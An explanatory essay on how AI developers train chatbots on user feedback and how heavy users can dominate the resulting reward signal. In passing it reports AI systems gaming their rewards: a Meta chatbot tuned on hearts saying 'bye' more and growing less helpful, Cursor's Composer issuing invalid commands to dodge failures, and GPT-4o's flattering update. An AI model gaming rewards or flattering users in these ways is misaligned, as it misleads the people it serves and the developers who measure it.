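# How heavy users shape what AI models learn from user feedback

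## How AI developers learn from their users' behavior

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Developers build the model in two stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge. During post-training, developers shape how it answers people. Much of post-training is preference learning, which trains the model to produce what people seem to prefer, based on their ratings, choices or behavior.

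Paid raters, who compare replies under written guidelines, have long supplied much of the evidence about which replies are better, and they still do. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can also draw on user feedback, meaning any signal from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies, conversation logs, and whether people come back. User feedback costs little and covers subjects that no rater knows. But it comes from whoever uses the product, and someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day can produce far more of it than someone who opens the app once a week. Heavy users might therefore shape the models out of proportion to their numbers. Whether they do depends on how the company processes the feedback and uses it in training.

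### From a click to a changed model

Meta has published an unusually full account of how it trains models on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. A heart serves the same purpose as a thumbs-up, and developers can train on thumbs-ups in the same way.

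The process starts with a log in which each record holds a reply, the prompt just before it, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a yes or no for whether the user gave the reply a heart. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Every other message counts as a "no", whether the user disliked the reply or, far more often, never thought of pressing anything.

Developers then filter the data they collect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a second Meta team, describes this stage for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, drops near-duplicate prompts and adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are opening turns and no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Han and colleagues filtered less. They noticed that users seldom reward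 a refusal, even when refusing is right, and tried to screen out the examples that taught this pattern. The screening barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety score.

The team used a million of these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Each score estimates the probability that a user will heart the reply. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time but useless, so the team raised the share of hearted replies in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%.

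The team then trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely in future, while a penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Two other reward models, trained on data from paid annotators, scored replies for helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and built three versions of the chatbot with the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. A user's click, which helped set the first reward model's parameters, now affects replies to people who never clicked on anything.

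The three versions then went into an A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behavior. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Even the 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1.0 to 1.28 hearts per thousand replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. The high-weight version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and said "bye" about four times as often as before, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

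Finally, user behavior can inform the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, lists what the company looked at before a launch: automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks, and a small A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had also added thumbs ratings to the reward signals used to train the withdrawn update, so the same kind of feedback was used first to train the model and then to evaluate it.

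### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Implicit feedback is behavior that a developer interprets as a judgment, such as continuing the conversation, asking for another attempt, or coming back the next day.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, though the literature often groups them with behavioral data. Han and colleagues call hearts "implicit signals", and Nie and colleagues treat written feedback, emoji reactions and regenerated replies alike as user behaviors. The grouping makes sense for an engineer, since all of these data come from the live product and most are a yes or a no. But it obscures who shapes the model, because explicit feedback overcounts people who like to click feedback buttons, while implicit feedback overcounts people who use the product a lot. These may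 or may not be the same people.

| Signal | Kind | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Explicit | The user approved enough to click | The reason, and the opinion of everyone who did not click |
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | Something displeased the user | Whether the reply was wrong or merely unwelcome |
| Choice between two replies | Explicit | Which reply the user picked | Whether both were bad, and whether the user read them |
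| Continuing the conversation | Implicit | Another message within a set time (ten minutes in Meta's character chats) | Whether the user was interested or was correcting a mistake |
| Regenerating a reply | Implicit | The user wanted another attempt | Whether the first attempt was bad or the user was curious |
| Accepting a code suggestion | Implicit | The user let the edit in | Whether the code was any good |
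| Returning on a later day | Implicit | The user still uses the product | Which reply, if any, brought the user back, and whether returning did any good |

Nie and colleagues measured the effects of some of these gaps. They found that users often don't rate a chatbot's clarifying questions and wait to rate its final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns to favor long answers over useful questions. Ratings also cluster around goodbyes, when the chatbot is mostly exchanging pleasantries. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed a lot between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the activity without judging the reply. The model also scored replies too highly when a good mood carried over from earlier turns.

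They concluded that models of user signals are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept two of them, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, and took their main reward from trained annotators' comparisons. Han and colleagues did optimize directly for hearts, so researchers at the same company have taken both positions. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They also warn that slow signals such as retention (whether a user is still active a set number of days after first use) are much harder to model, since no single reply accounts for them.

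### From choices to scores

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out the attraction of this: users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. To turn such choices into a reward model, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes as simple and widely used. If the reward model gives reply A the score a and reply B the score b, then

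P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training then compares that prediction with the user's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the reply the user picked. It is 0.31 if the user picked A and 1.31 if the user picked B, so the less expected choice leads to a bigger correction. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict the choices in the data as well as they can.

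Only the difference between two replies' scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so scores are hard to compare across prompts. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, hoping to find difficult ones for training. Long conversations scored low regardless of difficulty, and role-play and romantic chats supplied four times their proper share of the selected prompts. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several candidate replies varied most. Without that correction, people with long role-play conversations would have gained extra weight in training, even though nobody had decided to give it to them.

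The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. Fifty comparisons by one person count the same as one comparison each by fifty people, and a bored user's random click counts as much as a choice made after careful reading. Employers can test paid raters with planted questions, but a platform can't easily do that to its users. Cai and Li propose showing each user replies from a stronger and a weaker model and recording which the user prefers. If people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time overall and one user splits 50-50, that user is probably clicking at random, and the developer can drop those labels. The method needs a history for each user, so it is most informative about the people who have clicked most.

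Most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though, apply to a single reply, so the developer doesn't know what the user would have thought of another. A developer can train a reward model to predict whether a user will click to like a reply, as Han and colleagues did, or do without a reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm for single good-or-bad labels, as an example of the second approach.

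KTO compares the chatbot in training with a frozen earlier copy. For each labeled reply, it measures how much more likely the chatbot is to give that reply than the frozen copy is. It compares the result with a reference point, which is roughly how far the chatbot has drifted from the copy overall. Training pushes good replies above the reference point and bad ones below it, with less force once a reply is far from it in either direction. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Developers can also give good and bad labels different weights, which helps when one kind is scarce.

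### Three uses of the same data

Developers can use user data to train a reward model, to train the chatbot directly on the logs, or to choose which version to release. Heavy users could affect each of these in a different way.

Developers can train a reward model on users' clicks, then use it during training to score replies that no user has seen. A modest number of clicks can therefore affect a very large number of conversations.

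Direct training skips that intermediate judge. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses it for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show one only when that chance is at least 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

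Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns in a similar loop that produces an improved version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it.

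Nie and colleagues use both user data and reward models. They take prompts from real conversations, have their models write several replies to each, and train the chatbot on the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold. Reward models mostly determine which replies are kept, but users still have influence because the chatbot is trained most on the kinds of prompts that appear most often in the logs.

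Users in an A/B test help decide which model everybody gets, even though choosing a release involves no training. Lambert notes that whether users' choices train future models or only evaluate them depends on the application, and it is hard to tell which from outside. A company could truthfully say that it never trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still use them to choose its models. Live tests catch problems that scores miss. Nie and colleagues' twelfth version scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on a reward model they had trained on user traffic, but users' depth of engagement was 2.9% lower in the live test.

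### What the companies disclose

OpenAI trains on the conversations of individual ChatGPT users unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. After a user opts out, the company may train on a new conversation only if the user rates a reply in it with a thumbs up or down, and it may then use the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

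The European Union now requires a little more disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, including whether they trained on user interactions, from which services and with which types of data (text, images and so on), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it did not train on interactions with the model itself, which went on the EU market the day after the summary's date, but did train on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The summary gives no amounts for user data, and the form has no field for them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports grades for 38 such summaries, mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.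 OpenAI's disclosure under Californian law, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, lists users as a source of data but doesn't mention ratings.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses consumers' chats and coding sessions with Claude to train its models when their settings allow it. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

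None of these companies' documents gives a figure or rule for how much any one user counts. OpenAI discusses the relative weighting of its reward signals, but not of its users. Cursor describes its rewards in detail but says very little about its users. Nie and colleagues cap each character's share of the data and balance short conversations against long ones, partly for "power user retention", but they list no cap per user. Han and colleagues count hearts per prompt in their live test, so a person who sends a hundred prompts is counted a hundred times.

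Most developers probably use per-message weighting, in which every rating or message counts equally, so users who submit more have proportionally more influence. This is the default when a developer does nothing to change it. It is inferred from developers' silence on the subject, and a company could be capping or reweighting its users without disclosing it. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user's privacy, but unless some other identifier survives, whoever later trains on the feedback cannot tell whether a hundred ratings came from one person or a hundred.

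## How unevenly use and feedback are spread across users

Per-message weighting favors heavy users more when the data is spread more unevenly across users. Some people use a chatbot far more than others, a minority rate its replies, and some keep their conversations out of training.

### Messages per person

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending it 18 billion messages. That is about 26 messages per person per week, but the average doesn't show how much the heaviest users send. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, had a daily message count for every consumer account, but they report averages for groups of users rather than a distribution per person. People who signed up early have consistently sent more messages each than people who joined later. Among users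 who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public page of more recent figures, breaks messages down by topic, region, age and type of first name, and also gives no distribution per person.

OpenAI discloses more about workplace use. An employee at the 95th percentile of use sends six times as many messages as the median employee, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). For coding messages, the ratio is 17 to 1, according to VentureBeat's article on the same data, *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap*.

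These ratios don't directly give the share of messages that heavy users send, but one can estimate it by assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose that messages per person follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so a sixfold gap implies a standard deviation of σ = ln 6 / 1.645 ≈ 1.09. The share of all messages that comes from the most active people is then

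share = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and z is the cutoff for the group, 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. On this assumption the top 10% of employees send about 42% of the messages and the top 1% send about 11%. For coding, the 17-fold gap gives 67% and 27%. The true figures could be higher if a few people are even more extreme than a lognormal curve allows.

These are business customers, however, whose messages mostly stay out of training. The measure for consumers is rougher. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the typical power user uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, power users are those above the 95th percentile, and the comparison is with the median paying user. Reasoning tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces while working out an answer. Harder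 questions use more of them, so the figure reflects both how often people ask and what they ask.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may be making use even more uneven. In June 2026 the 10% of firms that used AI most generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. This comparison doesn't show how use varies among people within a firm. One instruction to an agent can now produce a very large amount of text, so the amount of text a person generates is a worse guide than before to how much they cared about the result.

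### How heavy users differ from light users

Uneven volume matters mainly if heavy users want different things from everyone else. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two groups. It covers English-language conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. To capture people from their first conversation, the study excludes anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months.

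The number of days on which each person used the chatbot follows a power law with an exponential cutoff. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of active days divides the number of people by the same factor, so there are many occasional users and a long tail of frequent ones. The cutoff means that the number of people falls faster than this among the most frequent users.

A random sample would have contained few people from that tail, so Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or over. This gave them 11,905 people and nearly 4.9 million messages. Sampling this way makes comparisons between levels of activity reliable, but it can't show what share of Copilot's messages heavy users sent. They divided people into low (1–10 days), middle (11–25) and high (26 or more) activity groups. Over six months, 26 days is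 about one day a week, so the high group starts at a fairly ordinary level of use.

People who used Copilot on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. Because these differences multiply, someone who used Copilot on ten times as many days as another person, with 1.5 times as many conversations a day and 1.5 times as many messages in each, would send 22.5 times as many messages.

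The groups used Copilot for different things:

| Subject | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% of conversations | 8.9% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Heavy users also wrote longer sentences, which Hicke and Tomlinson take as a sign of more complex requests. An AI classifier judged that heavy users completed more of their tasks, and their completion rate for summarization was 19 percentage points higher than that of light users. This measure is not very reliable, because two people who checked a sample agreed on only 62% of it, and many conversations marked "incomplete" contained no task, only a greeting. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the score as a measure of how concrete the request was.

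Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that light users grow into heavy users' habits with practice. Between the first and last quarters of each person's active days, message complexity rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%, while the differences between activity groups were about ten times as large. Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did over the six months, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. People who would become heavy users stood out from their first conversations. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) similarly found from other logs that people settle into a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions.

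This weakens one defense of per-message weighting, that heavy users are ahead of everyone else and a model trained on their data will eventually suit the rest. Light users mostly seem to be different people with different purposes. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured what people asked for and how they asked, and did not compare which replies they preferred. A programmer and a holidaymaker may well like the same kind of answer. If they do, the programmer's extra messages would change the mix of subjects in the training data without changing the model's style of answering.

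### Who agrees to share conversations

Developers can train only on conversations that users allow them to use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of training, and users who said they were under 18, so their figures describe roughly the people whose chats OpenAI could train on. The researchers don't say how many people opted out or whether those people were heavier users. If a heavy user opts out, only the conversations they rate enter the training logs.

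Who agrees to be recorded shapes public datasets even more. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, and required no account. The offer attracted people who knew the site and were willing to give up privacy in exchange. Over 10% of users' messages triggered at least one of two automated toxicity filters, mostly for sexual content. One jailbreak prompt, a ready-made text for tricking a model into breaking its rules, appeared 3,903 times from 211 internet addresses, an average of about 18 times each.

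Researchers have used WildChat to study how people use chatbots, to train models and to build tests, so it matters how unusual its users are. Hicke and Tomlinson compared an enlarged version, WildChat-4.8M, with Copilot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Measured by the purpose of conversations, WildChat's distance was 0.34 from Copilot's low-activity users and 0.26 from its high-activity users. Measured by subject, the distances were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat users thus most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the dataset over-represents power users.

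The resemblance holds even for people who used WildChat rarely. Programming made up 14.5% of the low-activity group's conversations and creative writing 21.6%, both well above the figures for Copilot's heaviest users. The skew therefore seems to come more from who found the site than from how often they returned. Copilot is also an unusual basis for comparison. At the start of the study, 62% of its tasks were simple lookups, as one would expect from a chatbot inside a search engine, so WildChat might look less unusual if compared with ChatGPT.

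WildChat is much less reliable on individual users because it has no accounts to tell them apart. Researchers group conversations by hashed IP address instead. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and hashing replaces it with a code that hides the address but is always the same for that address. Someone who connects from home, the office and a phone looks like several light users, while a university whose students share an address looks like one extremely heavy user. Zhao and colleagues also saw some addresses change in the middle of a conversation.

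Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks by dropping addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This cut 3,099 addresses, about 0.2% of the total, and with them 677,000 conversations, about 21%. Nobody can tell how many of those addresses were campuses, automated scripts or single devoted users, so these figures are not good evidence that a few people account for much of the use. The filter would also have removed a real person who held 162 conversations. In the remaining WildChat data, heavy and light users differed much less than they did in the Copilot data. Misidentifying users would shrink the differences by mixing the two groups, so the WildChat result is weak evidence that heavy users are like everyone else. The comparison between all WildChat users and all Copilot users avoids this problem because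 it doesn't depend on telling users apart.

Zhu and colleagues also relied on IP addresses, and their figures show how much measured concentration depends on which users researchers count. Their 2,032 "core users", who had at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days, were 26% of the users analyzed and produced 42% of the sessions. The analysis left out users with three sessions or fewer, who accounted for about 72,000 sessions, so there were at least 24,000 of them. With them included, the core users were at most 6% of users and produced 28% of the sessions.

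### Volunteers and voters

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, a project to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that a small number of power users supplied a significant share of the data, and warn that this could bias it. The website encouraged volunteers to contribute more by awarding points for completed tasks and ranking contributors on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards, although part of the score depended on how other volunteers judged the work.

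Payment can have the same effect. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one thing after another, because they earned more by finishing more tasks in the same time.

A single prolific contributor can be hard to spot in the finished data. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited SimpleQA, a 4,326-question test of factual knowledge, and traced all 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded to one contributor. Counting questions by country would have made the test look more international than it was. A user who rates hundreds of similar conversations could influence a reward model in the same way, although SimpleQA is a benchmark and not a set of user feedback.

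On voting sites, visitors compare the output of two models and pick a winner. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *3D Arena* (2025), which covers models that generate three-dimensional objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people, with a median of 8 votes per person and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of them cast more than 50 votes, and the paper takes these figures as evidence of broad engagement rather than a few "super voters". The published figures are not detailed enough to confirm this. That 3.7% is about 300 people with at least 51 votes each, so together they cast at least 12% of all votes, but they could have cast more than half.

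### Who rates replies

Arenas exist to collect votes. In an ordinary chatbot, users have to interrupt what they are doing to rate a reply, and few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often people rate replies in a coding assistant used by Google's own programmers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) measured the same for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. An earlier report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), also covers that chatbot.

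| Chatbot | Source | Share of replies rated |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, early users | *BlenderBot 3* | 3.4–4.0% liked |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Xu and colleagues | 2.3% liked, 2.2% disliked |
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | Nam and colleagues | 0.6% rated either way |
| Meta AI | Han and colleagues | About 0.1% given a heart |

The products are too different to compare directly, but many people came to BlenderBot to try a research demonstration, and such visitors may be more willing to give feedback than people with work to finish. At Meta AI's rate, someone who sent 26 messages a week would leave a heart about once every nine months.

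Most users never appear in the ratings. Only 31% of BlenderBot's users ever gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Google, Nam and colleagues selected only programmers with more than ten requests. These 372 people gave about 200 ratings in nine weeks, so at least 170 of them gave none.

There is little good evidence on how users who give feedback differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, but the association was weak (0.17 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to leave written comments. Of 78 people who had given no feedback, about a third didn't know that they could.

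Cooper and Zafiroglu stress that their sample isn't representative of ChatGPT users or of raters. They recruited partly on AI forums and partly from a paid panel that they had screened with a question about feedback, and 76% of their respondents had rated replies. Over half of those raters said they rated replies at least half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of 1% or less in the logs. The survey suggests that frequent users are more likely to rate a reply at some point, but it can't show how many ratings they leave.

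Raters also choose which replies to rate. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, people may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad, so both extremes may be over-represented. When Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers independently judge BlenderBot's replies, the crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked replies as good, compared with 83% of those with no feedback, so a like was only weak evidence that a reply was good.

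Xu and colleagues also found that adversarial conversations made up a larger share of messages than of likes. They labeled a conversation adversarial if an automatic filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. These conversations were slightly longer than ordinary ones (25 messages versus 22), but users liked only 1.5% of the replies in them, compared with 2.6% in ordinary ones. Hostile users would therefore have more influence on a model trained on BlenderBot's logs than on one trained on users' likes.

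Because ratings are scarce, developers can look for praise and complaints in what users write. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of programmers' messages. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all turns, 13 times as many as had ratings, with about 7% negative and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports such sentiment in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfaction about two and a half times as common as satisfaction. ChatGPT's users appear far more satisfied. Chatterji and colleagues' classifier found over four good interactions for every bad one by July 2025. The ratio was above seven for personal conversation and role-play but only 2.7 for technical help, so what the heaviest users use the model for could affect how positive the feedback looks overall.

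Inferring sentiment from users' messages includes people who never click thumbs up or down, but it also ties a user's influence more closely to how much they write, because every follow-up message is another chance to express a feeling. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four.

Heavy users almost certainly supply an outsized share of conversation logs, but it is much less certain that they supply an outsized share of explicit ratings. The number of ratings a person gives is the number of messages they send multiplied by the share of replies they rate. Someone who sends six times as many messages as the median user gives six times as many ratings if both rate the same share of replies, but no more than the median user if they rate a sixth as often. A light user who rates every reply could give more ratings than either.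 No company appears to have published the number of ratings per user, and Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how many ChatGPT users rate replies or who those users are.

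## How a few users' volume becomes weight in the reward

How much the most prolific raters can move a reward model depends first on how training adds the ratings up.

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. Under per-message weighting, developers average the loss over all the ratings. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, rewrote this kind of average as a sum over users. They were designing federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on people's phones, so they had to keep track of how much data each phone held. In their formula

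L = Σ (n_u / N) × F_u

n_u is the number of ratings from user u, N is the total number of ratings, and F_u is the average loss on that user's own ratings. The rewriting doesn't change the result. It shows that each user has a weight of n_u/N.

Users can also be weighted in other ways. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) gives each user's loss equal weight in the average, and notes that this matches weighting by data when everyone has the same amount. In recommender systems, the sampling method can set the weights in a way that is easy to miss. Drawing a fixed number of examples from each user gives light users more weight than drawing examples in proportion to activity, as *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) points out.

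### When volume changes the result

Suppose users choose between a validating reply, which supports what they already think, and a critical one. Let θ be the share of a user's choices that go to the validating reply, and n the number of choices that user makes. The per-user average is E[θ], where E means the average over people. The per-message average is the number of validating choices divided by the number of all choices, which is E[nθ]/E[n]. The difference between them is

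E[nθ]/E[n] − E[θ] = (E[nθ] − E[n]E[θ]) / E[n] = Cov(n, θ) / E[n]

The covariance, Cov(n, θ), is positive if people who rate more tend to prefer validation, and negative if they tend to prefer criticism. If volume and preference are uncorrelated, it is zero and the two averages are equal, even if some people rate much more than others.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 users:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
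|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 950 |
| Ratings per person | 100 | 2 |
| Total ratings | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| Choices that go to the validating reply | 80% | 40% |

The heavy users are 5% of the people but supply 72% of the ratings. The validating reply loses with 42% if every person counts equally, but wins with 4,760 of 6,900 choices, or 69%, if every rating does. The formula divides the covariance, 1.86, by the average number of ratings per person, 6.9, to get 0.27, which is the 27-point difference.

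A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained until its predicted win rate matches the one in its training data. If the validating reply's share of wins is p, its score settles at ln(p/(1 − p)) above the critical reply's. A share of 42% gives a gap of about −0.32, which favors criticism, and 69% gives +0.80, which favors validation. The same people making the same honest choices can therefore produce a reward for either, depending only on how much weight each person's choices get.

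The heavy users in this example rate fifty times as often as the light users, which may be unrealistic, but a much smaller gap would also flip the result. If the heavy users gave 13 ratings each, about six times the light users' rate, they would supply only a quarter of the ratings, and the validating reply would still win narrowly. A quarter is enough because the heavy users lean strongly towards validation, while the light users lean only mildly against it. If the heavy users were evenly split, even their 5,000 ratings would raise the validating reply's share to only 47%.

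To see what the formula implies for more realistic data, it helps to write the difference as

ρ × (SD of n / mean of n) × SD of θ

where ρ is the correlation between volume and preference and SD is the standard deviation. The sixfold and 17-fold gaps between heavy and typical users in OpenAI's workplace data imply a middle factor of about 1.5 and 4.3 respectively if usage is lognormal. Suppose that ratings are as uneven as messages, that people's preferences have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the correlation is a modest 0.2. Per-message weighting would then shift the average by about 8 points in the first case and 21 in the second. That is enough to reverse a close contest, but not a lopsided one.

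The correlation between users' volume and their preferences matters most here, but nobody seems to have published it for chatbot replies. The nearest measurement is of a different behavior. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, found that more active users of the phone maker OPPO's assistant were generally more likely to click on the queries it suggested. There is better evidence about what happens when volume and preference are correlated. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which one preference had ten times as much data as the others. The imbalance biased the learned reward, and agents that relied mainly on that reward did well only at tasks that suited the dominant preference.

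### How many people the ratings represent

Uneven volume has a cost even if heavy and light users want the same things, because the average then depends on fewer people. Survey statisticians measure this with a formula named after Leslie Kish:

effective number of users = (Σn)² / Σn²

This is the number of equally weighted users whose average would be as precise as that of the unequally weighted data. In the example it is 6,900² / 503,800, or about 95 out of 1,000. If each person always made the same choice, the standard error of the 69% figure would be about four percentage points. Mistaking the data for 6,900 independent votes would give a standard error of half a point.

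If everybody rated twice as often, the effective number of users would still be 95. On the lognormal assumption, the effective number is about 31% of the actual number for the sixfold gap and 5% for the 17-fold one. A company with hundreds of millions of users would still have enough after that loss, except perhaps for a rare language or an unusual subject with few raters. But adding users wouldn't remove the 27-point distortion, because the covariance doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

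Statisticians in other fields know this problem as size-biased sampling, in which larger units are more likely to enter a sample. If a school asks its students how big their classes are, the average answer will exceed the average class size, because large classes contain more students to ask. In the ratings example, the average person left 6.9 ratings, but a rating picked at random came, on average, from someone who left 73. Dividing the total of 6,900 ratings by 73 gives 95 again, so the effective number of users can also be read as a measure of size bias. A developer who reads ratings at random to learn about users will mostly see ratings from heavy users.

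Biostatisticians call cluster size informative when the number of observations per person is related to the outcome. In dental studies, for example, people with severe gum disease have often lost teeth, so an average over teeth understates how much disease the average patient has. Neither average is simply wrong, since one describes teeth and the other describes patients.

Per-message weighting has a reasonable defense. Heavy users also receive most of the chatbot's replies, so a model trained on pooled ratings might please people in more conversations, even if it pleases fewer people. This defense works only if people's ratings are proportional to the replies they receive. Someone who receives as many replies as another user but rates ten times as many of them gets ten times the weight, which the defense doesn't justify. It also assumes that a satisfying reply is worth the same to everyone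 and that people's ratings are a good guide to that worth.

Surveys of anglers and park visitors suffer from avidity bias, because an interviewer at the gate is far more likely to meet someone who comes every week than someone who comes once a year. The usual correction divides each person's weight by their number of visits. It can't account for people who never visit, because they have no answers to reweight. Applying such weights or caps to chatbot users has the same limit, along with other problems. Most users probably never rate a reply, so even a perfect per-user average of ratings would cover only those who do.

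### One score for people who disagree

A reward model can match the pooled preference between two replies exactly through the gap between their scores. With three or more replies, there may be no set of scores that matches the pooled preference for every pair, and the scores the model learns then follow a voting rule.

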